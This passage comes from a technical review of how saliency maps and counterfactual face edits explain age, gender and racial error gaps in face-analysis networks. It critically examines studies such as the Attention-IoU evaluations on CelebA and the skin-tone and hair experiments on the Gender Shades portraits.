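The gap fell by about half or more in every network. In ConvNeXt and Swin, it fell because scores for older people rose. In MobileNetV3, nearly half of the reduction came from worse results for adults.

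Two other methods used age. One trained the network to estimate age as a second task, and the other gave it age as an input. Both usually improved scores for older people, but training Swin to estimate age left its score for them slightly lower than before (0.751).

Gaya-Morey and colleagues also compared ConvNeXt's heatmaps before and after the weighted training. For "sadness", the new network focused more on the brows of adults and older people, and more on the edges of older people's mouths. It also confused older people's sadness with disgust less often. They conclude that the change in focus was key to the improvement for older people.

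The results for "neutral" contradict this. This expression improved most for older people, and the gain was the largest in the study, but ConvNeXt's heatmaps for it remained largely unchanged. The best versions of Swin and MobileNetV3 also improved clearly on neutral older faces without a notable change in their heatmaps. The new networks probably learned to interpret the same areas differently, for example by no longer treating every wrinkled forehead as a frown.

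The researchers compared the maps by eye, so they could have missed a small change. A pixel-level average also can't show whether the network distinguishes a permanent wrinkle from a frown line in the same place. Still, the "neutral" case is good evidence that an error gap can shrink a lot without a visible change in focus.

### The CelebA "Attractive" audit

*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, by Sieun Park and Yuanmo He, compares groups by age and gender. Park and He took a ResNet-18 already trained to classify everyday objects, kept all its convolutional layers fixed, and trained only the final layer to predict CelebA's "Attractive" label. They used two other yes/no labels in CelebA, "Young" and "Male", to form four groups. For each group, they averaged the Grad-CAM maps of the 64 photographs with the highest "Attractive" scores.

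| Group | Areas the averaged map highlights | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | Central face, especially the nose and mouth | 0.812 | 0.950 |
| Older women | Central face, along the nose towards the mouth | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Young men | Forehead and mouth | 0.772 | 0.800 |
| Older men | Upper forehead, and weakly the lower face and neck | 0.920 | 0.398 |

Differences in average precision between groups don't match differences in focus regions. Young and older women have similar maps, but their average precision differs by 0.147. Older women and young men have different maps, but almost the same average precision. The low average precision for older men is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the upper forehead. These comparisons don't rule out an effect of focus, because average precision also depends on how common the "Attractive" label is in each group.

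Park and He call this part of their audit exploratory and say the maps describe only the selected photographs, not the whole groups. They add that the maps don't identify which properties of a region the network used or explain the differences in average precision. The main comparison is between young women and older men, so it can't separate the effect of age from that of gender.

The selection of photographs is the most serious of these limits. The map for older men uses the 64 that the network scored as most attractive, and the low average precision suggests that annotators had not labeled many of them attractive. The map may therefore partly show what led the network to wrong answers. The top 64 photographs of young women probably include few such mistakes. A celebrity can also appear in CelebA many times, so 64 photographs may show far fewer than 64 people.

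ResNet-18 averages its final feature maps and applies a single output layer, so Grad-CAM gives each feature map the same weight on every photograph. All differences between the groups' maps therefore come from how strongly the photographs activate the fixed layers' features, which the network learned from objects, not faces. One of these features might respond to the edge between hair and skin, which could explain the bright upper forehead in older men's maps, but nobody has tested this.

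### Age estimators

Some of the clearest differences between age groups appear in networks that estimate age. Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Aging Clock Models*, review several such studies, including one from 2017 by Agustsson and colleagues. Here are its results next to those of two other papers:

| Source | Youngest faces | Middle group | Oldest faces |
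|---|---|---|---|
| Agustsson and colleagues | Forehead and the space between the eyes | Fairly even across the face | Chin and neck |
| *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation* (2020) | Centre of the two eyes (0–3 years) | Eyes, nose and mouth (20–35 years) | Forehead, brow, eyes and nose (65–100 years) |
| *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) | Around the eyes (one baby) | No strong region (one 50-year-old) | Around the eyes (one 96-year-old) |

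The sources agree that the area around the eyes is important in the youngest faces, but they disagree about the oldest. One obvious reason is that their maps measure different things.

In the 2020 paper, the network, called DLDL-v2, gives each age from 0 to 100 a probability. The researchers made a class activation map $A^k$ for each age $k$ and added the maps up, weighted by the probabilities $\hat p_k$:

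$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{100} \hat p_k\,A^k$$

If the network assigns a fairly high probability to ages near 70, this map mostly shows the evidence for those ages. For a baby, it mostly shows the evidence for ages near 0. Comparing these maps is a bit like comparing the "cat" map for a photo of a cat with the "dog" map for a photo of a dog. The differences are expected and aren't a sign that the network treats one group worse.

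The paper shows its maps as a row of example photographs for each age group, without averaging them. For an occlusion test on whole datasets, the researchers covered each of 49 squares and seven horizontal stripes in turn and measured how much the average error grew. On ChaLearn16, a set of everyday photographs, covering the nose and eyes increased the error most. They didn't split these results by age, so the test doesn't show directly whether the network depends on different regions in infants and older people.

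*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* shows that even a single face has no single correct map. The method explains the difference between the estimated age $f(x)$ and a reference age $\tilde y$ that the researcher chooses:

$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y$$

The values on the map add up to roughly the difference in years between the estimated age and the reference age. If the network estimates that someone is 90, the values across the face total about 80 years with a reference age of 10, but only about 10 years with a reference age of 80. For the 96-year-old in the table, every facial feature contributed when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed when it was 80.

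Kalyakulina and colleagues summarise this study as showing that the whole face matters in older people. That matches the map for a reference age of 10, but not the one for 80. Some of the disagreement in the literature may come from summaries that leave out the reference age. A study of race and age estimation would need to use the same reference age for every group.

In the paper's baby picture, the hairline and hat became more important as the reference age increased. The paper suggests that the network may have mistaken the hat for white hair. One photograph can't establish this, but hats could differ between age groups in a dataset.

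*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives a clearer example of such a confounder. It used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer, down to the pixels. In a network that sorts faces into age bands, a broad smile counted as evidence against "60 and over". The paper points out that smiling only predicts age if the training data contains no smiling older people. A map showing only which regions the network uses would mark the mouth as important for judging older faces, but wouldn't show that the smile counted against the older band.

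In the same network, baldness counted as evidence both for "0 to 2" and for "60 and over", and against "25 to 32". The top of the head could therefore be a focus region for both babies and older people. Guest and colleagues raise a related objection, that the areas highlighted in heatmaps of age estimators may not correspond to any concept a person could describe.

More recent work has started to average such maps and test them. *XpertAI* (2024) averages LRP maps over a group of older people and compares the results for different reference ages. As expected, the maps showed much more evidence for a high age when the reference was young people than when it was 77-year-olds. The researchers then replaced the older people's eyes or mouths with those of the dataset's average face. The younger mouths increased the estimated age in many cases.

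Most people would guess the opposite, which shows why a map needs a test of this kind. Someone who saw a heatmap highlight an older person's mouth could easily assume that the wrinkles around it raise the estimate. The pasted mouth may also have made the rest of the face look older by contrast, or the network may have responded to the pasted mouth's edges. Repeating the replacement with mouths from other older people would show how much of the effect comes from the pasting.

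### Why the results differ

In these studies, maps for different groups tend to look alike when the task and the mapped output are the same. This is true of the racial groups in the two ArcFace networks, the age groups in expression recognition, and the young and older women in CelebA. The larger differences mostly appear when the mapped output changes, such as from one expression or estimated age to another. The men in CelebA are the main exception, but their maps come from a small and unusual selection.

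The nearly identical mean maps are limited evidence that the network uses the same features for everyone, because a method too coarse to show a difference can also produce similar maps. When John and colleagues tried Score-CAM on faces, it mostly highlighted a large central area. Huber and colleagues also note in their frequency study that Score-CAM can't be applied to recognition networks without changes. Fu and Damer describe weighting the feature maps by the layer that produces the list of numbers, but don't specify which score they used.

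The choice of method can make a large difference on recognition networks. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) used a removal test like Zhang and Günther's to compare nine methods. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the average accuracy was 50.0% for an adapted version of Grad-CAM and 23.4% for CorrRISE (lower is better). CorrRISE is the paper's own method, but the seven other methods also beat standard Grad-CAM. The comparison didn't include Score-CAM.

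The same paper concludes from CorrRISE maps of eight pairs of faces, of various genders, ethnicities and ages, that the method has no significant bias across demographic groups. Eight pairs are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the network had judged all of them correctly.

The number of faces used for each map also varies, from thousands per group for ArcFace to 64 in the CelebA audit and one person per age in the 2021 age study. A map of one 96-year-old may reflect that person's glasses or lighting rather than age. Each study also used its own photographs, so a difference in the highlighted regions could reflect how people of a certain age or race tend to appear in that collection.

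The simplest way to narrow down the cause would be to run two saliency methods on the same network and the same matched photographs, then compare the groups with a permutation test. If only one method shows a difference between the groups, the method itself is a likely cause. If both do, the next step is to find out whether the difference comes from the faces or the photographs.

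## Relating saliency scores to group errors

Most of the comparisons so far relied on someone looking at two heatmaps and describing how they differ. A researcher who measures focus as a number can instead calculate it for many networks or groups and check whether it changes with the error rates. If the two change together, a difference in focus could be causing the error gap, but a third factor could also be changing both. If they don't, focus is a less likely cause.

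### How Attention-IoU compares two maps

The best-developed score of this kind is Attention-IoU, from Serianni and colleagues. Ordinary intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two shapes share by the total area they cover, so it needs shapes with sharp outlines. Attention-IoU also works for heatmaps, whose values change gradually. The researcher divides each map by its total, which gives $\hat M_1$ and $\hat M_2$, and then calculates

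$$B = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (\hat M_1)_{ij}\,(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{(\hat M_1)_{ij}+(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. Suppose two maps have four cells each, for the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth. The first is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), so they overlap only at the eyes. The numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of the two maps is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and its squares add up to 0.375. The score is 0.25/0.375, or about 0.67.

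Ordinary IoU would give 0.33, because the maps share one of the three cells they cover. This matters when comparing papers, because *SegDebias* (2025) uses the name Attention-IoU for a different formula, which calculates ordinary IoU on only the brightest part of the map.

Serianni and colleagues use the formula in two ways. The *mask score* compares a network's map with an outline of the feature it should use, such as the hair for "blond hair". The *heatmap score* compares the map for one label with the map for a protected attribute, a property that shouldn't influence the answer. They calculate each score for every photograph and then average the results.

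A mask score also depends on the size of the feature. A map of 49 cells that all have the same value scores $4/(3+49/m)$ against a feature covering $m$ cells. That is 0.73 for hair covering 20 cells and 0.15 for a mouth covering two, although the map highlights neither. Mask scores are therefore easier to compare for the same feature than across different features.

### A case where focus and errors move together

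Serianni and colleagues first tested the score on Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. They varied the share of training images in which the bird matched its background from 50%, where the background doesn't help identify the bird, to 100%, where it always indicates the type of bird. They trained 20 networks at each level. Bird and background matched in half of the test images.

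| | 50% matching | 100% matching |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Mask score for the bird | 0.72 | 0.42 |

As the training bias increased, the networks relied less on the bird and more on the background, and they made more errors on birds in the "wrong" place. A second type of network, EfficientNetV2-S, showed a very similar pattern. Serianni and colleagues write that the fall in the score almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in accuracy, but accuracy fell by 74% and the score by 42%. The score therefore can't be converted into an error rate, although it moves in the same direction as accuracy.

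The training bias changed both the saliency scores and the error rates, so the experiment doesn't strictly prove that the shift in focus caused the errors. That is still the obvious explanation, because the researchers changed only how often the background matched the bird.

Even in this simple dataset, some errors would not show up in the mask score. Serianni and colleagues give the example of landbirds that appear in flight whenever the background is water. The network could focus on the bird and still misclassify it because few training images show landbirds in flight.

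### No strong relation on CelebA

For faces, they used 30,000 CelebA photographs that come with outlines of features such as the hair, nose and lips. They trained ResNet-50 networks to predict CelebA's 40 yes/no labels, and calculated mask scores for the 17 labels with a matching outline. For each label, they divided the test photographs into four groups, by whether the label applied and whether CelebA labeled the person Male. Across the 17 labels, they found no strong relation between the mask score and either worst-group accuracy or average precision adjusted for how common each label is.

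This is evidence against a simple rule that a network focusing on the right feature makes fewer errors on its worst group. However, the comparison was unlikely to reveal such a rule even if it existed, because each point is a different label, and labels differ in difficulty and feature size.

Attributes also differ in how reliable their labels are. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label faces independently, and only 12 of 40 common attributes reached 95% consistency. For "high cheekbones", "pointed nose" and "oval face", agreement was essentially random. They estimate that about 20% of CelebA's "yes" labels for "mouth slightly open" are wrong, compared with 2% of its "no" labels. A network could focus on the right part of the face and still score poorly on labels like these.

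Serianni and colleagues also left out any group that made up less than 1% of the test photographs (about 45 images). This avoids very noisy accuracy figures, but the rarest groups are often the ones on which a shortcut fails.

### Lipstick, eyeglasses and moustaches

The heatmap score gives more detail about individual labels. Serianni and colleagues compared each label's map with the map for Male, and set the result against the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the network's two predictions. The MCC is 0 when two yes/no answers are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. These are the results for five labels, ignoring the sign of the MCC:

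| Label | MCC with Male | Heatmap score with Male |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The lowest heatmap score of any label was 0.63, for black hair, so 0.65 is close to the bottom of the range actually seen.

The lipstick network's map covers the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, though the mouth alone should be enough to detect lipstick. The proportions are nearly the same as in the map for Male. The network seems to use signs that the person is a woman to predict lipstick, which is usually right in CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was moderately high despite a low mask score. If fewer than about 45 test photographs showed men labelled as wearing lipstick, the 1% rule excluded the group most likely to expose this shortcut. Eye make-up could also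 explain why the map covers the eyes, because it often goes with lipstick.

The high score for eyeglasses has a more benign cause. Glasses cover the eyes, which the network also uses to predict Male. To check whether the two labels depend on the same features, Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks to predict Male, some only on people with glasses and others only on people without. In the networks trained on people with glasses, the map for Male shifted from the eyes to the mouth. The network therefore probably gets information about gender from the eyes and not the glasses, even though both produce a bright area in the same place.

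Averages can also hide differences between groups. For "mustache", the heatmap score was 0.94 on photographs of women, but only 0.84 on men with a moustache and 0.82 on men without one. Nearly everyone with the label is a man, so the network can predict "no" by recognising a woman, but among men it has to detect the moustache itself.

### Changing the correlation in the training data

Blond and wavy hair are about equally correlated with Male, yet the map for blond hair resembles the map for Male more than the map for wavy hair does, especially around the eyes. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained new networks on equal-sized subsets of the photographs in which the correlation between each hair label and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1.

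For wavy hair, the heatmap score fell as the correlation weakened. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.785. For blond hair it was 0.007, so changing the correlation made no measurable difference to the score. The researchers suspect an unlabelled confounder, a property associated with both blond hair and gender that remains after the labels are rebalanced. Hair length and the amount of visible hair are plausible candidates, since other researchers have found hidden biases in CelebA involving both.

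But blond hair could also be a case like eyeglasses. People with blond hair often have light eyebrows, which are a legitimate clue to hair colour, and eyebrow shape is a clue to gender. Both would make the eyebrows bright on the map, regardless of the correlation in the training data. Training the blond-hair network on photographs with covered eyebrows would help distinguish the two explanations.

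Serianni and colleagues expect that methods which rebalance the data might work poorly for blond hair. However, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reports that rebalancing helped with the same two labels, blond hair and gender. In the most biased training set, only 25 of 5,000 blond people were men and only 25 of 5,000 non-blond people were women. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of about 21%. This accuracy rose as the researchers added more photographs of the rare combinations while keeping the total constant.

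The saliency score also fell, from 0.96 to below zero, as the training data approached balance. To compute it, three networks rank the regions of the image: the network under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict gender. The score is the correlation between the test network's ranking and the gender network's ranking, after removing what the balanced network's ranking can explain.

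The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. On the scale that Serianni and colleagues used, the correlation in the second study's training data ran from −0.99 to −0.2, which overlaps with their range only between −0.5 and −0.2. The focus for blond hair may therefore change mainly when the bias is extreme. The second study also tested a single pair of labels, which avoids comparing easy labels with hard ones. It is therefore the better evidence that focus and group errors can change together on faces, although the change in training data again affected both.

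Finding gender information inside a network does not show how biased the network is. A simple classifier could predict gender from the final features of the most biased network almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.982. The AUC for the balanced network was 0.972, even though that network's worst-group accuracy was much higher.

### Scores for a chosen region

A simpler approach is to pick a suspicious region in advance. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, trained a ResNet-50 to detect smiles on CelebA photographs selected so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. They drew a rectangle around the necktie area and measured its share of the map. They also compared maps from before and after applying several methods for reducing bias:

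$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\big(p^{\text{before}}_{ij}-p^{\text{after}}_{ij}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the rectangle, $|R|$ is its number of pixels, and $p_{ij}$ is the map's value at pixel $(i, j)$. A second measure, DIF, is the share of pixels in the rectangle whose value fell. If four pixels change from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), ADR is 0.1 and DIF is 50%. A t-test checks whether the average drop across photographs is larger than expected by chance.

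These measures can be misleading when a map has negative values. On photographs of smiling people with neckties, the necktie area counted strongly against "smiling". If a pixel goes from −0.3 to 0, the network relies on it less, but ADR records a change of −0.3, as if the network relied on it more.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues measured the error gap between people with and without neckties. They calculated the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate between the two groups and used the larger one. This measure is called equalized odds, and 0 means no gap. They conclude that methods that move the focus away from the necktie tend to reduce the gap, and vice versa.

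Their results also include clear exceptions. One method changed only the cut-off score above which the network classifies a face as smiling. This changed which faces the network misclassified, but the maps stayed the same because the weights did not change. The method with the smallest error gap only modestly reduced the focus on the necktie in the averaged maps, while another method nearly eliminated that focus.

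Mape, Lucero and Sy, in *BiasX*, start from the errors instead. For each misclassified face, their software finds the bright areas of the heatmap and matches them to features such as the lips or nose. The bias score for feature $f$ is

$$B_f = \big|P_f^{\text{women}} - P_f^{\text{men}}\big|$$

where $P_f$ is the share of a group's misclassified faces on which the map highlights that feature. If the lips are highlighted on 30 of 50 misclassified women and 9 of 20 misclassified men, the score is |0.60 − 0.45| = 0.15. The overall BiasX score is the average over all features.

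Mape and colleagues trained 45 gender classifiers on data with between 10% and 90% women. Equalized odds rose sharply as the data became more skewed, while the BiasX score stayed fairly stable. The correlation between the two was −0.138 (p = 0.364), which the researchers see as a sign that BiasX provides additional information.

The BiasX formula could explain much of this lack of correlation. It uses only the proportions within each group's errors, so the score wouldn't change if a network misclassified ten times as many women but highlighted the same mix of features. The lack of correlation is therefore weak evidence that focus and errors are unrelated, but it does mean that a low BiasX score doesn't guarantee a small error gap.

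### Strength of activation instead of location

All these scores depend on where a map is bright. In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly a layer responds to a face, without using the location. For each feature map in the layer, they calculated the average value, and then took the highest of these averages, $\lambda$. The activation ratio compares the groups with the weakest and strongest response:

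$$\Lambda = \frac{\min_k \lambda_k}{\max_k \lambda_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means that every group $k$ activates the layer equally. Dividing saliency maps by their totals removes this kind of difference.

They compared gender classifiers trained on 18,000 photographs, 90% from one racial group and 5% from each of two others, with classifiers trained on equal numbers from each group. One of the three groups combined Black and Indian faces. The ratios below come from the last convolutional layer and only 15 test photographs, while the accuracy gaps (the highest group accuracy minus the lowest) come from 18,000.

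| Network | Trained mostly on | Activation ratio | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Asian faces | 0.83 | 1.6 points |
| VGG | Black and Indian faces | 0.69 | 1.8 points |
| VGG | White faces | 0.82 | 4.3 points |
| VGG | All groups equally | 0.93 | 0.9 points |
| ResNet | Asian faces | 0.90 | 2.7 points |
| ResNet | Black and Indian faces | 0.85 | 3.6 points |
| ResNet | White faces | 0.90 | 2.2 points |
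| ResNet | All groups equally | 0.99 | 0.8 points |

Balanced training gave the highest ratio and the smallest gap for both types of network. The networks classified all 15 photographs correctly with very high confidence, so the ratio showed a difference that accuracy on those photographs could not.

The activation ratio is much less reliable as a measure of the size of the accuracy gap. The network with the lowest ratio, 0.69, has a gap of 1.8 points, while the network with the largest gap has a ratio of 0.82. In three of the six unbalanced networks, the group with the weakest activation wasn't the one with the lowest accuracy. Each ratio is based on so few photographs that some of this could be chance. Serna and colleagues recommend using activation to supplement accuracy.

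### What a version for race or age would need

The Attention-IoU study uses gender as its protected attribute, so its results don't show whether focus explains racial or age gaps. Age would be easier to add, because CelebA has a crude "Young" label. For race, a researcher would need another dataset. *MAAD-Face* (2020) covers 47 attributes. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) describes them as including demographics and skin types, with over 120 million labels for 3.3 million images. That is about 36 labels per image, so many images lack labels for some attributes. A face parser could supply the outlines for the mask score.

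The heatmap score would also need a network that predicts race or age group. With more than two groups, the researcher would have to make a separate comparison map for each one. Race and age also affect the whole face, so a map for either could overlap with almost any other map simply because both cover the centre of the face, as with the maps for eyeglasses and Male.

A study of eye disease avoids the need for such a map by comparing the groups' mean maps directly. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, trained a ResNet-50 to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. Their Explanation Consistency Score for two groups is

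$$\text{ECS}(g_1,g_2) = 1 - \text{JS}(\mu_{g_1}\,\|\,\mu_{g_2})$$

where $\mu_g$ is a group's mean map, scaled to add up to 1, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The network detected 77% of cases in patients of Indian origin but only 54% in White patients. Yet each group's average score against the other groups was between 0.89 and 0.92 with Score-CAM. The scores remained high when they compared only patients at the same stage of the disease.

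The researchers found no significant association between a group's saliency score and the network's performance on that group, but with only five groups, nothing short of a perfect match between the two rankings would have been significant. They also used maps only from correctly classified photographs. The gap in performance between groups consists of missed cases, so the comparison left out the photographs most likely to explain it.

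A version for faces could fix both problems by training, say, 20 networks on different mixes of racial or age groups, as Serna and colleagues did on a smaller scale. For each network, the researcher would calculate the difference in mask score between two groups, with misclassified faces included, and the difference in error rate between the same groups on matched photographs. The resulting 20 pairs of numbers for a single task would be enough to detect a fairly strong relation between focus and errors.

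## Altering the face to find what drives the errors

A third factor could explain a correlation between saliency scores and error rates. A stronger test is to change one property of a face, keep everything else the same, and run the same network on the altered copy, called a counterfactual face. If making the same change to every face shrinks the gap in error rates between groups, the property was part of the cause.

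A property can cause errors without causing the gap. In this invented example, a researcher makes two different edits to the photographs of both groups:

| | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
| Everyone has long hair | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| Everyone has better lighting | 2% | 14% | 12 points |

Both edits in the table reduce errors, but only the first narrows the gap between the groups. Poor lighting raises the error rate by 2 points in each group, so it can't explain why group B's rate is higher. A saliency map can suggest which part of the face to edit, but not whether a property contributes to the gap or raises errors equally in both groups.

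### Recolouring the skin

Muthukumar and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on 1,204 portraits, their close copy of the *Gender Shades* benchmark. In August 2018, IBM's gender classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women, 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women, and more than 99% of the men in both skin-tone groups.

They first changed the skin tone. They converted each portrait to a format that stores brightness separately from colour, and found that darker and lighter skin in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness. So they could recolour a face by changing one number per pixel, and they did this in two ways.

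The simpler method finds the most common brightness among the skin pixels and adds a constant to shift it to a new value. The results often look unnatural. As written, the formula also brightens the hair, eyes and background. The second method, optimal transport, gives the skin the same spread of brightness values as another person's skin while changing the portrait as little as possible. Its results look more realistic, but it took up to a minute per image, which limited the experiments to ten target skin tones.

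| | Brightness shift | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women whose score changed by 0.1 or less when lightened | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Darker-skinned women classified correctly only when lightened | 5 of 212 | 9 of 212 |
| Lighter-skinned women whose score changed by 0.1 or less when darkened | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| Lighter-skinned women misclassified only when darkened | 0 of 296 | 2 of 296 |

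Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect, which is broadly right, but "5 of 212" understates the effect. The classifier had misclassified only about 37 of the 212 women, so lightening their skin corrected roughly 14% of the errors with one method and 24% with the other. If lightening caused no new errors, it closed 2.4 or 4.2 points of the 16-point gap, depending on the method.

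The average change in score shows a similar pattern. For darker-skinned women, optimal transport, the more realistic edit, had a small but detectable effect (95% confidence interval −0.071 to −0.003, which excludes zero). Most of the errors remained after either edit, though, and scores hardly changed for women whose "male" score was above 0.9.

Another way to isolate skin tone is to compare people of the same race. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two experiments by Krishnapriya and colleagues on false matches between Black men in MORPH. They took pairs of different men whose similarity scores were high enough to risk a false match, and pairs with middling scores. If darker skin caused false matches, the men in the first set should have been darker-skinned. Three people rated the skin tone in each photograph on a six-step scale, and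 the ratings barely differed between the sets for either of two recognition networks.

The second experiment corrected the colours first, using the standard grey background of the mugshots. Before correction, an automatic method placed most of one man's 150 photographs in the three lightest skin types. Afterwards, it placed most of them in types III to V. The two sets still had similar skin tones. Almost none of the men had ratings of I or II, so the experiments provide little evidence about the difference between very light and very dark skin. But they make it unlikely that skin tone alone drives false matches among Black men.

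### How much of the gap hair explains

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair (29 of 33, by their count). They labelled every woman's hair as short or long and compared the IBM classifier's accuracy:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
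| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

The classifier does worse on short-haired women, and more of the darker-skinned women have short hair, so hair must account for some of the gap. Standardisation gives an estimate of how much. It recalculates one group's accuracy as if that group had the other group's mix of hair lengths. With their own mixes, the two groups' accuracies are

$$0.72 \times 75 + 0.28 \times 92 = 79.8, \qquad 0.46 \times 90 + 0.54 \times 99.5 = 95.1$$

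which is a gap of 15.4 points before rounding. If only 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, their accuracy would be

$$0.46 \times 75 + 0.54 \times 92 = 84.2$$

The hair mix therefore accounts for about 4.4 points of the 15.4-point gap. Giving the lighter-skinned women the darker-skinned women's hair mix instead lowers their accuracy to 92.7% and closes only 2.5 points. Most of the gap remains either way. The table shows a gap of 15 points among short-haired women and 7.5 among long-haired women.

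These figures are rough, because the rates in the table don't match the overall accuracies of 82.5% and 98.5%, and the mismatch is too large to come from rounding. At the table's rates, misclassified short-haired women would make up 4.6% of all lighter-skinned women, about three times the group's overall error rate of 1.5%. If we instead use the count of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women, 29 of whom had short hair, the hair mix accounts for about 3.2 points.

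Standardisation also compares different women instead of editing the same face. Women with short hair may be older or wear less make-up than women with long hair, so part of the 4.4 points may be due to age or make-up.

Muthukumar and colleagues thought it too hard to change a hairstyle convincingly, so they removed the hair by cropping the portraits tightly around the face. IBM's service wasn't flexible enough for this, so they trained new gender classifiers on cropped CelebA photographs. One used IBM's face features and correctly classified 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. Others used a ResNet-50 and had gaps of 15 or 20 points between the two groups, depending on a setting.

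The gap was about as large without hair as with it, so hair isn't needed to produce a gap of this size. But IBM's original classifier may still have used hair, because the new classifiers were trained on images without it and had to learn other cues.

### Lips, eyes and cheeks: the missing step

With skin and hair mostly ruled out, Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the parts of the face that gender classifiers do use. They searched for a sufficient explanation, the smallest part of an image that gets the same label when the network sees nothing else. For an image $X$ with label $k$, the method looks for the fragment $\Delta$ that minimises

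$$c\cdot\max\Big\{\max_{k'\neq k} f(\Delta)_{k'} - f(\Delta)_k,\; -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\|\Delta\|_1 + \|\Delta\|_2^2$$

Here $f(\Delta)_k$ is the network's score for label $k$ when given only the fragment. The first term is lowest when the original label's score exceeds the alternative's by at least $\kappa$. The other two terms grow with the amount of image that remains, so they favor smaller fragments. The constants $c$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the terms.

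Averaged over all the women, the explanations showed the lips, eyes and cheeks, while those for men showed the nose and forehead. The women's lips often looked pink or red, which Muthukumar and colleagues link to the make-up worn by celebrities in the training photographs. They also cite a study of facial measurements that found differences in the cheekbones and lips of women of European and African descent, and suggest that a network trained mostly on women of European descent would do worse on women of African descent.

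This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't connect the lips to the gap. The method needs access to a network's internals, which IBM's service didn't offer, so the researchers explained a small network they had trained on 162,768 CelebA images. It had a similar gap (70.5% against 86.8%), but two networks can have similar gaps for different reasons. The averages also combine darker- and lighter-skinned women, so they can't show whether the network used different regions for each group. The racial part of the explanation comes entirely from the facial measurements.

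Separate averages for the two groups and for the misclassified women would have been a useful first step. To test whether lips contribute to IBM's error gap, one would have to alter them in the portraits and see whether the gap changed.

John and colleagues expected their CelebA gender network to rely on the mouth, jaw and cheeks, but its mean saliency map was brightest at the corners of the eyes. They suspected that the network was using eye make-up as a cue, so they collected a few photographs from the internet of people with and without it. In every case, make-up lowered the network's confidence that a man was male. The network was also less confident that women were female when they wore no make-up, but this drop was smaller. The predicted gender changed for some people, particularly East Asian men.

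This is how a saliency map should be used. The researchers used the map to find a region, guessed which property in that region mattered, and then varied it. But the evidence is thin. They don't report how many people they tested or the average change, and a photograph with make-up may also differ in lighting or retouching. Adding make-up digitally to the same photograph would better isolate its effect.

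John and colleagues also suggest that commercial gender classifiers may fail on women and on some racial groups because they rely on make-up. This could explain the gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women only if darker-skinned women wore less make-up in the test photographs or the classifiers detected it less well on them, and nobody measured either.

### Face shape: clusters and average faces

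Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, tried to measure face shape directly. They fine-tuned five networks to classify gender on FairFace, which has fairly similar numbers of images for most racial groups. All five were least accurate on Black women. Four of them classified 80–84% of Black women and 90–94% of White women correctly, while the fifth did badly on all women. Roughly balanced training data hadn't removed the gap.

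Krishnan and colleagues then drew 500 men and 500 women at random from each of FairFace's seven racial groups. Software located 68 landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the mouth, and a clustering algorithm sorted the faces into two clusters by the landmarks' positions. One cluster held 92% of the Black faces, and the other held 62.8% of the faces from the remaining six groups. When they clustered only Black faces, most of the men and women ended up in the same cluster. They conclude that Black women's faces differ in shape from other women's and resemble Black men's, and that this could be why networks misclassify Black women.

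Two things weaken the first result. The cluster with 920 Black faces also contained 37.2% of the 6,000 faces from other groups, or about 2,230, so Black faces made up less than a third of it. Landmark positions depend on head pose, which FairFace doesn't control.

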